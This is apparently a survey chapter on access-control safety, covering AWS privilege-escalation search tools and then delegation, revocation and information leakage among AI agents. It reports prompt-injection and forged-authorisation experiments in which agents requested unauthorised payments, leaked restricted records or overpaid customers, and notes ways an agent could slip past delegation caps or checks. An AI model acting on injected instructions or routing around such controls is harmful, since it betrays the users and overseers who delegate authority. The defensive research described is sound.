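Shevrin and Margalit model the policies, the identities the attacker controls and the effects of AWS actions. A model checker searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a target, such as reading a certain bucket. They simplify each policy to three states: original, updated and deleted. They treat an updated policy as allowing everything, because an attacker who can rewrite a policy will make it as permissive as possible.

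They first planted escalation paths in data from a large financial institution with nearly 100 accounts. On a laptop, the program found paths of one to five steps in single accounts with 200 to 700 resources, taking between 4 and 38 seconds. For a two-step path in a group of accounts, the times were longer:

| Accounts | Time to find the path |
|---|---|
| 5 | 26 s |
| 10 | 63 s |
| 20 | 84 s |
| 40 | 149 s |
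| 80 | 389 s |

These times contradict the paper's abstract, which claims that the method handles tens of accounts in under a minute.

In a second test, the institution's security team asked 141 questions about systems not yet in use. The program found paths for 99 of the questions. About 60% of all the paths had one step, meaning that the principal could already reach the target, sometimes legitimately. Only two paths had five steps.

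Shevrin and Margalit estimate that about half the findings needed fixing. They count every path of two or more steps as a real attack. These paths make up 40% of the findings, so the estimate assumes that about a sixth of the one-step paths were mistakes. Changing a single policy was usually enough to block most of the paths to a target.

One of the mistakes came from copying a policy from one account to another. The policy contained a deny statement for a role in the first account, and the second account had a role with the same name. Nobody had updated the account number in the statement, so it did not restrict the second role.

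The search is finite because it has several limits, each of which could hide a path:

| Limit | What the search could miss |
|---|---|
| 10 steps | longer paths |
| a fixed number of new resources of each type | paths that need more new resources |
| a fixed number of identities under the attacker's control | paths that need more identities |
| only actions that change policies or appear in known attacks | paths that use other actions |
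| targets within a single account, in the security team's test | paths through other accounts |

In Sandhu's typed models, one new subject of each type can represent any number of new subjects of that type. This does not apply directly to AWS because its policies also match names. For example, dept1/New and dept2/New are both roles, but only dept1/New can read the classified files. A model that allows only one new role would miss an escalation path that needs both.

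Shevrin and Margalit write that the target was unreachable in the 42 cases where the search found no path. The search alone cannot establish this, and they advise examining such cases further. They left out the part of the algorithm that can prove safety, and even a proof would cover only the actions and resources in the model.

The model can also report false paths, because the program treats any condition the model does not recognise as true in an allow statement and false in a deny statement. Shevrin and Margalit ran the attacks they found as scripts in a test environment and judged all the results from the security team's questions to be correct.

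### Graph tools and known patterns

PMapper represents users and roles as a graph and looks for chains in which one can act as another. Pacu and Cloudsplaining look for known patterns of dangerous permissions. To build another program, TAC, Hu and colleagues reviewed more than 14,000 AWS operations and found 219 kinds of *permission flow*, each a way for one entity's permissions to reach another. For example, anyone who can create an access key for a user can act with that user's permissions.

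TAC repeatedly adds the permissions that the attacker can gain until nothing changes. In a 2026 revision of the paper, Hu and colleagues tested it on three sets of policies. The table gives the share of escalations that each program missed:

| Program | 500 generated cases | 31 public cases | 2 company cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMapper | 12% | 29% | 100% |
| Pacu | 20% | 32% | 100% |
| Cloudsplaining | 26% | 39% | 100% |
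| TAC | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every program finished most cases in less than a second. TAC took up to 40 seconds on the larger company case, which had 251 entities and 2,826 permissions. Both company cases required at least five steps.

The results support the claim that the older tools miss paths, but TAC's perfect score is weaker evidence. A language model generated the 500 cases, partly from the same published attack descriptions Hu and colleagues used to develop TAC. Every case contained an escalation, so the tests could not measure how often a program flags a safe policy. Hu and colleagues say that false alarms are impossible because each program reports a concrete path.

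That argument depends on TAC's model, in which permissions only accumulate. Shevrin and Margalit note that an attacker in AWS may lose permissions by attaching a policy that contains a deny statement. A later step may then fail. TAC's graph also records only the permissions that entities hold. If it leaves out permissions blocked by a deny statement, it may miss a path that opens when the attacker deletes the statement, but if it ignores deny statements, it may include blocked paths.

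Accumulation also lets TAC finish in polynomial time. *CloudLens* (2024) treats cloud attacks as a planning problem, and its supplement proves that finding an attack path is NP-hard. In its model, an identity can assume only one role in any attack plan, so choosing one role rules out others. TAC involves no such choice, which probably explains the difference in complexity.

### Questions about a partly hidden policy

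Companies may not want to show an outside tester their complete policies, so a second version of TAC works with only the users, roles and services that a customer chooses to reveal. It queries the customer about one permission at a time, such as whether a certain role can change a function's code, and the customer may refuse to answer. After each confirmed permission, the program computes what else the attacker could gain, and a model trained by reinforcement learning selects the next query.

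Hu and colleagues tested this version with simulated customers, limiting the number of questions and counting refusals towards the limit:

| Cases | Question limit | Escalations missed |
|---|---|---|
| 500 generated | 10 | 57% |
| 500 generated | 100 | 27% |
| 31 public | 10 | 26% |
| 31 public | 20 | 0% |
| 2 company | 60 | 0% |

With a limit of 100 questions, the program used an average of 19 for each escalation it found. The generated cases had about 8,400 possible questions, so its method of selecting them worked well. The perfect score on the public cases is less impressive because they had only about 27 possible questions.

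The policy may still be unsafe even if this version finds no path, because a path may pass through a role the customer has hidden or depend on an answer the customer refused to give. Some of the paths this version missed in the tests may have been impossible to find for this reason.

### Other tools and other clouds

Commercial tools for checking cloud settings mostly look for individual mistakes, such as overly permissive policies or unused credentials. According to *SkyEye*, these tools often cannot model escalations with several steps.

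Hu and colleagues expect their method to work for Google Cloud and Azure, where permissions also pass from one entity to another. The search algorithm would stay the same, but someone would first have to review each provider's operations to find the ways permissions can flow. This review also continues on AWS, because each new service may add operations that let permissions spread in new ways.

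## Predicting how far authority delegated to AI agents can spread

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as reading a file or sending an email, and receives the result before choosing the next. Agents can pass parts of a task to other agents, including ones they started. If Alice lets an agent read the payroll file, she faces the safety question again, with subjects that can create more subjects as they work and whose choices are hard to predict.

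### Where an agent's authority comes from

Users often delegate authority through OAuth, a standard that lets an application act for someone without learning that person's password. The application receives a token listing its permissions, called *scopes*, such as reading email. These typically cover only part of what the user may do. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, argue that an agent also needs its own identity, so that an access check can tell whether the user or the agent is acting, and that the agent should act only under a user's delegation.

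Tools are another source of authority. A database tool may log in with its own password, so an agent that calls it may read records that neither the agent nor its user has permission to read. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a design in which a custodian keeps such credentials and carries out only the operation that the user approved.

OAuth fits less well when one agent passes work to another. In Ibrahim and Li's example, a coding agent delegates a task to a ticketing agent on behalf of a developer. This requires several nested tokens, whose contents stay fixed once issued. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) says that an OAuth extension can record who acts for whom along such a chain, but that it does not compute a narrower scope for each agent or forbid harmful combinations, such as reading a confidential document and then emailing an outsider.

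### A delegation chain as commands

Three commands in the notation of the 1976 paper are enough for a small illustration of delegation:

```
command SPAWN(parent, child)
    create subject child
    enter delegate into cell (parent, child)
end

command DELEGATE_read(giver, receiver, file)
    if delegate is in cell (giver, receiver)
       and read is in cell (giver, file)
    then enter read into cell (receiver, file)
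end

command RECALL_read(giver, receiver, file)
    if delegate is in cell (giver, receiver)
    then delete read from cell (receiver, file)
end
```

Suppose Alice can read the payroll file and has the delegate right over the assistant, and the assistant has the delegate right over the helper. Two uses of DELEGATE_read then let the helper read the file.

Agents can create other agents without limit here, but safety is still easy to decide. No command copies the delegate right, and SPAWN enters it only for a new child, so new agents never complete a chain of delegate rights between two existing ones. An existing agent can gain the read right only if a chain already leads to it from someone who can read the file, and a simple graph search finds every such chain.

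DELEGATE_read tests two rights, so this system falls outside the decidable class that allows one test per command. Safety is still decidable while the command only copies a right, but it becomes undecidable if developers can add commands that turn any combination of rights into a different right, because such commands, together with SPAWN, can simulate a Turing machine.

Revocation does not complicate the search either, because no command requires a right to be absent. Revocation would matter if a rule let an agent email outsiders only when there was no record of it reading confidential files. Deleting that record would then let the agent email outsiders, just as removing Bob from the Trainee role opened a path in the administrative policy.

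Capping the depth of delegation helps when the rules are more complicated. If each level of delegation is a type, and agents at one level can create only agents at the next, no chain of creations leads back to the same type. Safety is then decidable for any rules that never delete anything, by Sandhu's result for typed models. Each agent may still start any number of others, but the cap has to cover every way of starting one. An agent can get around it by starting another through a cloud service that doesn't record levels.

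### What an agent will do and what it could do

In *SoK*, a survey of agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) call an agent safe if no input can make it generate actions that violate a fixed permission set. They prove that no algorithm can decide, for every agent, whether it is safe. Given any Turing machine M and input w, they describe an agent instructed to ignore everything else, simulate M on w, and perform a forbidden deletion if and only if M halts. Such an algorithm would therefore solve the halting problem.

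The construction assumes an agent that has unlimited external memory and follows its instructions exactly. More importantly, the theorem is about what the agent will attempt, and an access check outside the model can refuse the deletion whether or not M halts. The theorem shows only that nobody can always predict which requests the check will have to refuse. That is weaker than Shi and colleagues' conclusion that static access control is "structurally incapable" of governing agents.

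An agent with permission to read Alice's email can use that permission to summarise a meeting or to collect links for resetting her passwords. A permission check allows both uses because each only requires reading her email.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, attribute the difficulty of verifying an agent's safety to the tools it uses. Their agent runs a harmless program p on its input and, if p halts, runs a dangerous program q. The unsafe inputs are therefore exactly those on which p halts. For a suitable p, no algorithm can decide which inputs are unsafe, and no procedure can list exactly the safe ones. They also show that every program that predicts whether agents are safe is wrong about some agent, which runs the predictor on its own description and does the opposite of what is predicted.

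Franco and Gershenson write that the question is decidable but PSPACE-complete when the agent's context, values and running time are limited. They count a program as dangerous if it computes the same function as a dangerous program, even if no one has identified the original. No filter can recognise exactly these programs. A filter that allows only programs on an approved list avoids this problem but blocks many harmless ones.

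Both proofs start from the halting problem itself, not from the 1976 theorem about access matrices. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman asked whether any sequence of permitted commands could leak a right, which does not depend on predicting anyone's choices. The two questions have different answers:

| Question | Permissions fixed | Permissions can change |
|---|---|---|
| Will this agent use a forbidden right? | undecidable | undecidable |
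| Could it hold that right, if agents did everything the rules allow? | look up its permissions | undecidable in general, decidable for some rules |

An analyst who assumes that every agent will do whatever it is able to do can ignore what the agents compute. When permissions are fixed, this assumption removes the difficulty that Shi and colleagues identified. When permissions can change, a second difficulty remains, because the commands themselves perform the computation in Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's 1976 construction. Assuming the worst about the users doesn't remove this difficulty, since they never have a real choice in that construction.

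Under this assumption, every agent that can read email counts as a possible thief of password links, which causes false alarms about agents that would only ever summarise meetings.

### Narrowing authority at each step

Several proposals from 2026 restrict delegation so that the starting permissions limit all later ones. Muruaga's system gives each agent a scope consisting of resources, types of action, classes of data and forbidden combinations of actions. When one agent delegates to another, software outside the model passes on only the resources, action types and data classes that the new agent's role also allows. Forbidden combinations can be added but never removed. The system also sets budgets, including a maximum depth of delegation and a ceiling on total risk, which can only fall along the chain.

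Muruaga then defines BR(pᵢ) as the set of resources that agent pᵢ can still reach within its scope and remaining risk budget, and proves that

BR(pᵢ) ⊆ BR(pᵢ₋₁)

at every step. The proof requires each agent to inherit the risk its delegator has already used up. Suppose the payroll file counts for 0.5, and the assistant has used 0.2 of a budget of 0.6. The assistant can no longer open the file. If the helper started again with a full 0.6, the assistant could simply delegate the job.

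The theorem compares each agent with the one that delegated to it. If an assistant starts ten helpers, each may stay within its own limit while together they exceed the assistant's, unless they all draw on one shared count. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, observed this kind of failure in simulated customer service, where agents with separate approval limits paid customers more than a shared cap allowed in 47 of 60 runs.

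The guarantee also requires every action to pass through the checks. An agent allowed to edit cloud policies could give new rights to a program whose requests do not pass through the checks, much like the attacker who created a new role in Amazon's cloud.

Muruaga's second theorem states that no permitted sequence of actions produces a forbidden combination, provided the list of combinations is complete and the system handles requests one at a time. To test the checks without relying on a model's resistance to manipulation, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one:

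| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| stealing data in AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% |
| destructive actions | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The fall in the last two rows came from checking each action against the user's declared task. The zero in the first row follows from the theorem if the list includes the relevant combination, so it shows that the list suited this benchmark. It does not show that someone could write a complete list for a company. Agents also completed fewer legitimate AgentDojo tasks, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

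*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that limits each delegated capability by purpose, operation, destination and depth of delegation. Two models proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of 45 manipulated cases, and the system blocked all of them. In a separate study of 90 runs with several turns each, the leakage rate fell from 0.844 to 0.20, and agents still completed every task. If the rate counts runs, one in five still leaked, which would be a lot for data as sensitive as a payroll file.

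A delegate can still use rights it already had, even when the delegator limits what it passes on. In a classic example, a compiler was allowed to write to a system directory so that it could keep statistics there. A user told it to write debugging output to the billing file in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the file. Security researchers call such a program a *confused deputy* because it uses its own authority to carry out a request from someone who lacks that authority.

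*Proof-of-Continuity* (Gallo, 2026) therefore ties authority to the request instead of the program. A request starts with a set of privileges C₀, selected at the origin, and each later step carries a set Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ, along with evidence that it continues the previous step. No step can use a privilege outside C₀ or regain one that an earlier step dropped. Under this scheme, the compiler could not overwrite the billing file, because the user's request would not carry the right to do so.

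The proof takes two lines because the rule nearly states its own guarantee. Enforcing the rule is harder. Gallo assumes that nobody can forge the evidence and leaves its construction to a companion system. The compiler also needs to record its statistics, which the user has no right to write, so Gallo allows C₀ to contain operations that a user may cause but not perform. A policy translates these into local permissions at each step, and a careless translation can allow what the rule was meant to prevent.

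### Taking authority back

Ending an agent's authority is harder than deleting an entry from a matrix, because work may continue after the agent stops. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example with a worker program shared by two users, say Alice and Bob. Under Alice's authority, the worker has reserved something with an outside service, and a message to complete the purchase is waiting in a queue. Alice cancels the task, revokes her token and sees the local process exit, but the service may still accept the message. Shutting down the worker would be a poor remedy because it would also end Bob's work.

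For each task, the protocol records the smallest sets of users whose authority is enough. If the sets are {Alice} and {Bob}, either user is enough, and if the only set is {Alice, Bob}, the task needs both. When Alice withdraws, work that relied on her may continue only if it switches to a set without her. Each service also installs a *fence*, a check that refuses later operations under her old authority.

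If every registered service confirms its fence and the records of messages between services match, the protocol certifies that Alice's old authority cannot cause any more protected operations. If evidence is missing, the result is "indeterminate", even after a timeout. The certificate covers only registered services and does not undo what happened before the fences.

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol in 17 simulated cases without real service providers, and all 17 had the expected outcome. The late operation went through when the controller only cancelled the task or only retired the authority, but not when it also installed fences. These tests show that the program follows its specification, but not how many real services could supply the evidence it needs.

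VERA, a system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, applies the same idea to edges in a delegation graph. If someone revokes an edge, a shared agent keeps its access as long as another independent path supports that access.

Tokens that expire after a fixed time are a cruder solution. Tallam's *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a proof by Parakhin that, with such tokens, the number of unauthorised operations can grow with the agent's speed. If an agent performs 20 operations a second and its token stays valid for five minutes after revocation, it can carry out 6,000 unauthorised operations. Requiring renewal after every 50 operations limits the number to 50 at any speed.

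### Permissions combined across agents

An organisation can also look for dangerous combinations before it runs any agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) cites Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman for the difference between the permissions people have now and those they could acquire, but analyses only the present ones. It produces a graph of agents much like an attack graph, except that an edge means possible influence instead of a known way to take control.

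Two agents *meet* if one can write to a resource that the other can read, or if they can send each other messages. An edge joins them if, in addition, their permissions span distant parts of the organisation. The distance between two resources is

F × 2^−(2D+1),

where D is the depth of the smallest organisational unit containing both, and F is between 1 and 2, depending on sensitivity. For resources in different departments, D is 0 and the distance is between 0.5 and 1. For two in the same department but in different teams, D is 1 and the distance is at most 0.25. A threshold of 0.4 would therefore keep only links between departments.

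Parisel's analysis treats an agent as having the permissions of every agent it can influence, directly or through others. Parisel acknowledges that this can overstate an agent's authority, since influencing another agent does not mean controlling it. The threshold can also exclude a real path. Suppose a finance agent can only write a payroll summary, the assistant can only read that summary and write to an engineering folder, the helper can only read the folder, and none of them can exchange messages. Each adjacent pair shares only one resource, so both distances are zero, and any threshold above zero removes both edges. Yet the assistant can copy the payroll figures into the folder, where the helper can read them. Bishop and Snyder's test for information flow would find this path.

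Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, instead examined what existing coding agents can do under 13 settings. They listed 599 outcomes, such as reading a credentials file, and worked out the smallest groups of users, agents and reviewers that could bring about each one. This resembles Snyder's count of conspirators, although they count a user who approves a request as well as the agents that act. Some of their results are:

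| Agent and setting | Possible outcomes | Outcomes that need two participants |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, asks for approval | 597 | 279 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 0 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 0 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 473 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 7 |

The names of the settings don't reliably indicate how much authority an agent has. The Full access setting hardly changes what Codex can achieve, but lets the agent do all of it without the user. OpenCode's Plan setting stops the main agent from editing files with the usual tool, but the agent can still change them through the command line. Gemini CLI's Plan setting also removes the command line, leaving only 76 outcomes.

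Agents that Codex starts have the same authority as the agent that started them. Chen and colleagues call this replication because it adds another holder of the authority without anyone else taking part. They state that their system-wide measures have an exact finite form even if the number of agents grows without limit, as long as the settings and rules stay fixed. Their analysis groups participants with the same authority into a single class, much as one stand-in can represent many subjects in Sandhu's models.

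### When agents pass on information

An agent can leak a file by describing it. Ma and colleagues tested this in 90 runs in simulated companies, using ten models and three business domains. A requester asked for information through an agent that could consult a specialist with access to restricted records. A separate list specified which fields the requester was allowed to see.

Restricted information reached the requester in 70 of the 90 runs. Rates for individual models ranged from 11% to 100%. The specialist could have asked what the requester was allowed to see, but it never did. The agent in between passed on 70 of the specialist's 73 disclosures, so it added little protection. Leakage also varied by field. In the personnel domain, performance ratings reached the requester in 21 of 30 runs, and salaries in none.

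In Bishop and Snyder's terms, this is a de facto transfer, because the requester never gains the right to read the records. Their can.know test would detect the leak. A test that tracks only rights would miss it, and so would Bishop's can.snoop test, which treats careless disclosure as cooperation.

Ma and colleagues then made each request carry the requester's permissions, as Gallo proposes for authority in general. In 20 new runs with one model, no restricted information reached the requester, and all 20 still produced a response to the task. The change takes effect at the specialist, where the system can still withhold a field, so it would not help with information the agents had already exchanged.

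Such an analysis also requires knowing who can communicate with whom. If supposedly isolated agents found an unsanctioned way to exchange messages, for example, a graph of granted rights would omit that route.

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses separate graphs for who can send messages to whom, whose signatures can authorise an action, and who can request it. In one example, an agent receives a false message that someone has approved a $100 expense. If payment needs signatures from two of three people, it takes two compromised signers to produce a valid authorisation. Zhu and colleagues call the smallest number of signers who can do this the *authority cut*.

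In one experiment, they gave four models false claims with invalid authorisations in 48 tasks. A check in the payment tool examined each authorisation before anything happened:

| Model | Requested the action | Action carried out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

The last column is zero because the tool is designed to reject every invalid authorisation, so an agent may try actions it cannot complete. Someone who looked only at requests would judge two of these systems dangerous, even though the completed actions show no difference between the four.

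The check cannot detect a false claim that is properly signed. In another experiment, with 80 tasks, Llama never carried out the action on a false claim when too few signers were compromised, and always did when enough were. This is weak evidence about models in general, because Zhu and colleagues included only models that had behaved as expected in a pilot, and only Llama qualified.

They also varied the route by which messages reached the agent that acted. When the final text stayed the same, none of 27 comparisons showed a large effect. When agents along the route could rewrite the text, ten of 27 showed one, but no effect recurred in three or more models. The content of a message may therefore matter more than its route for predicting what an agent will do, and a graph of rights doesn't record either.
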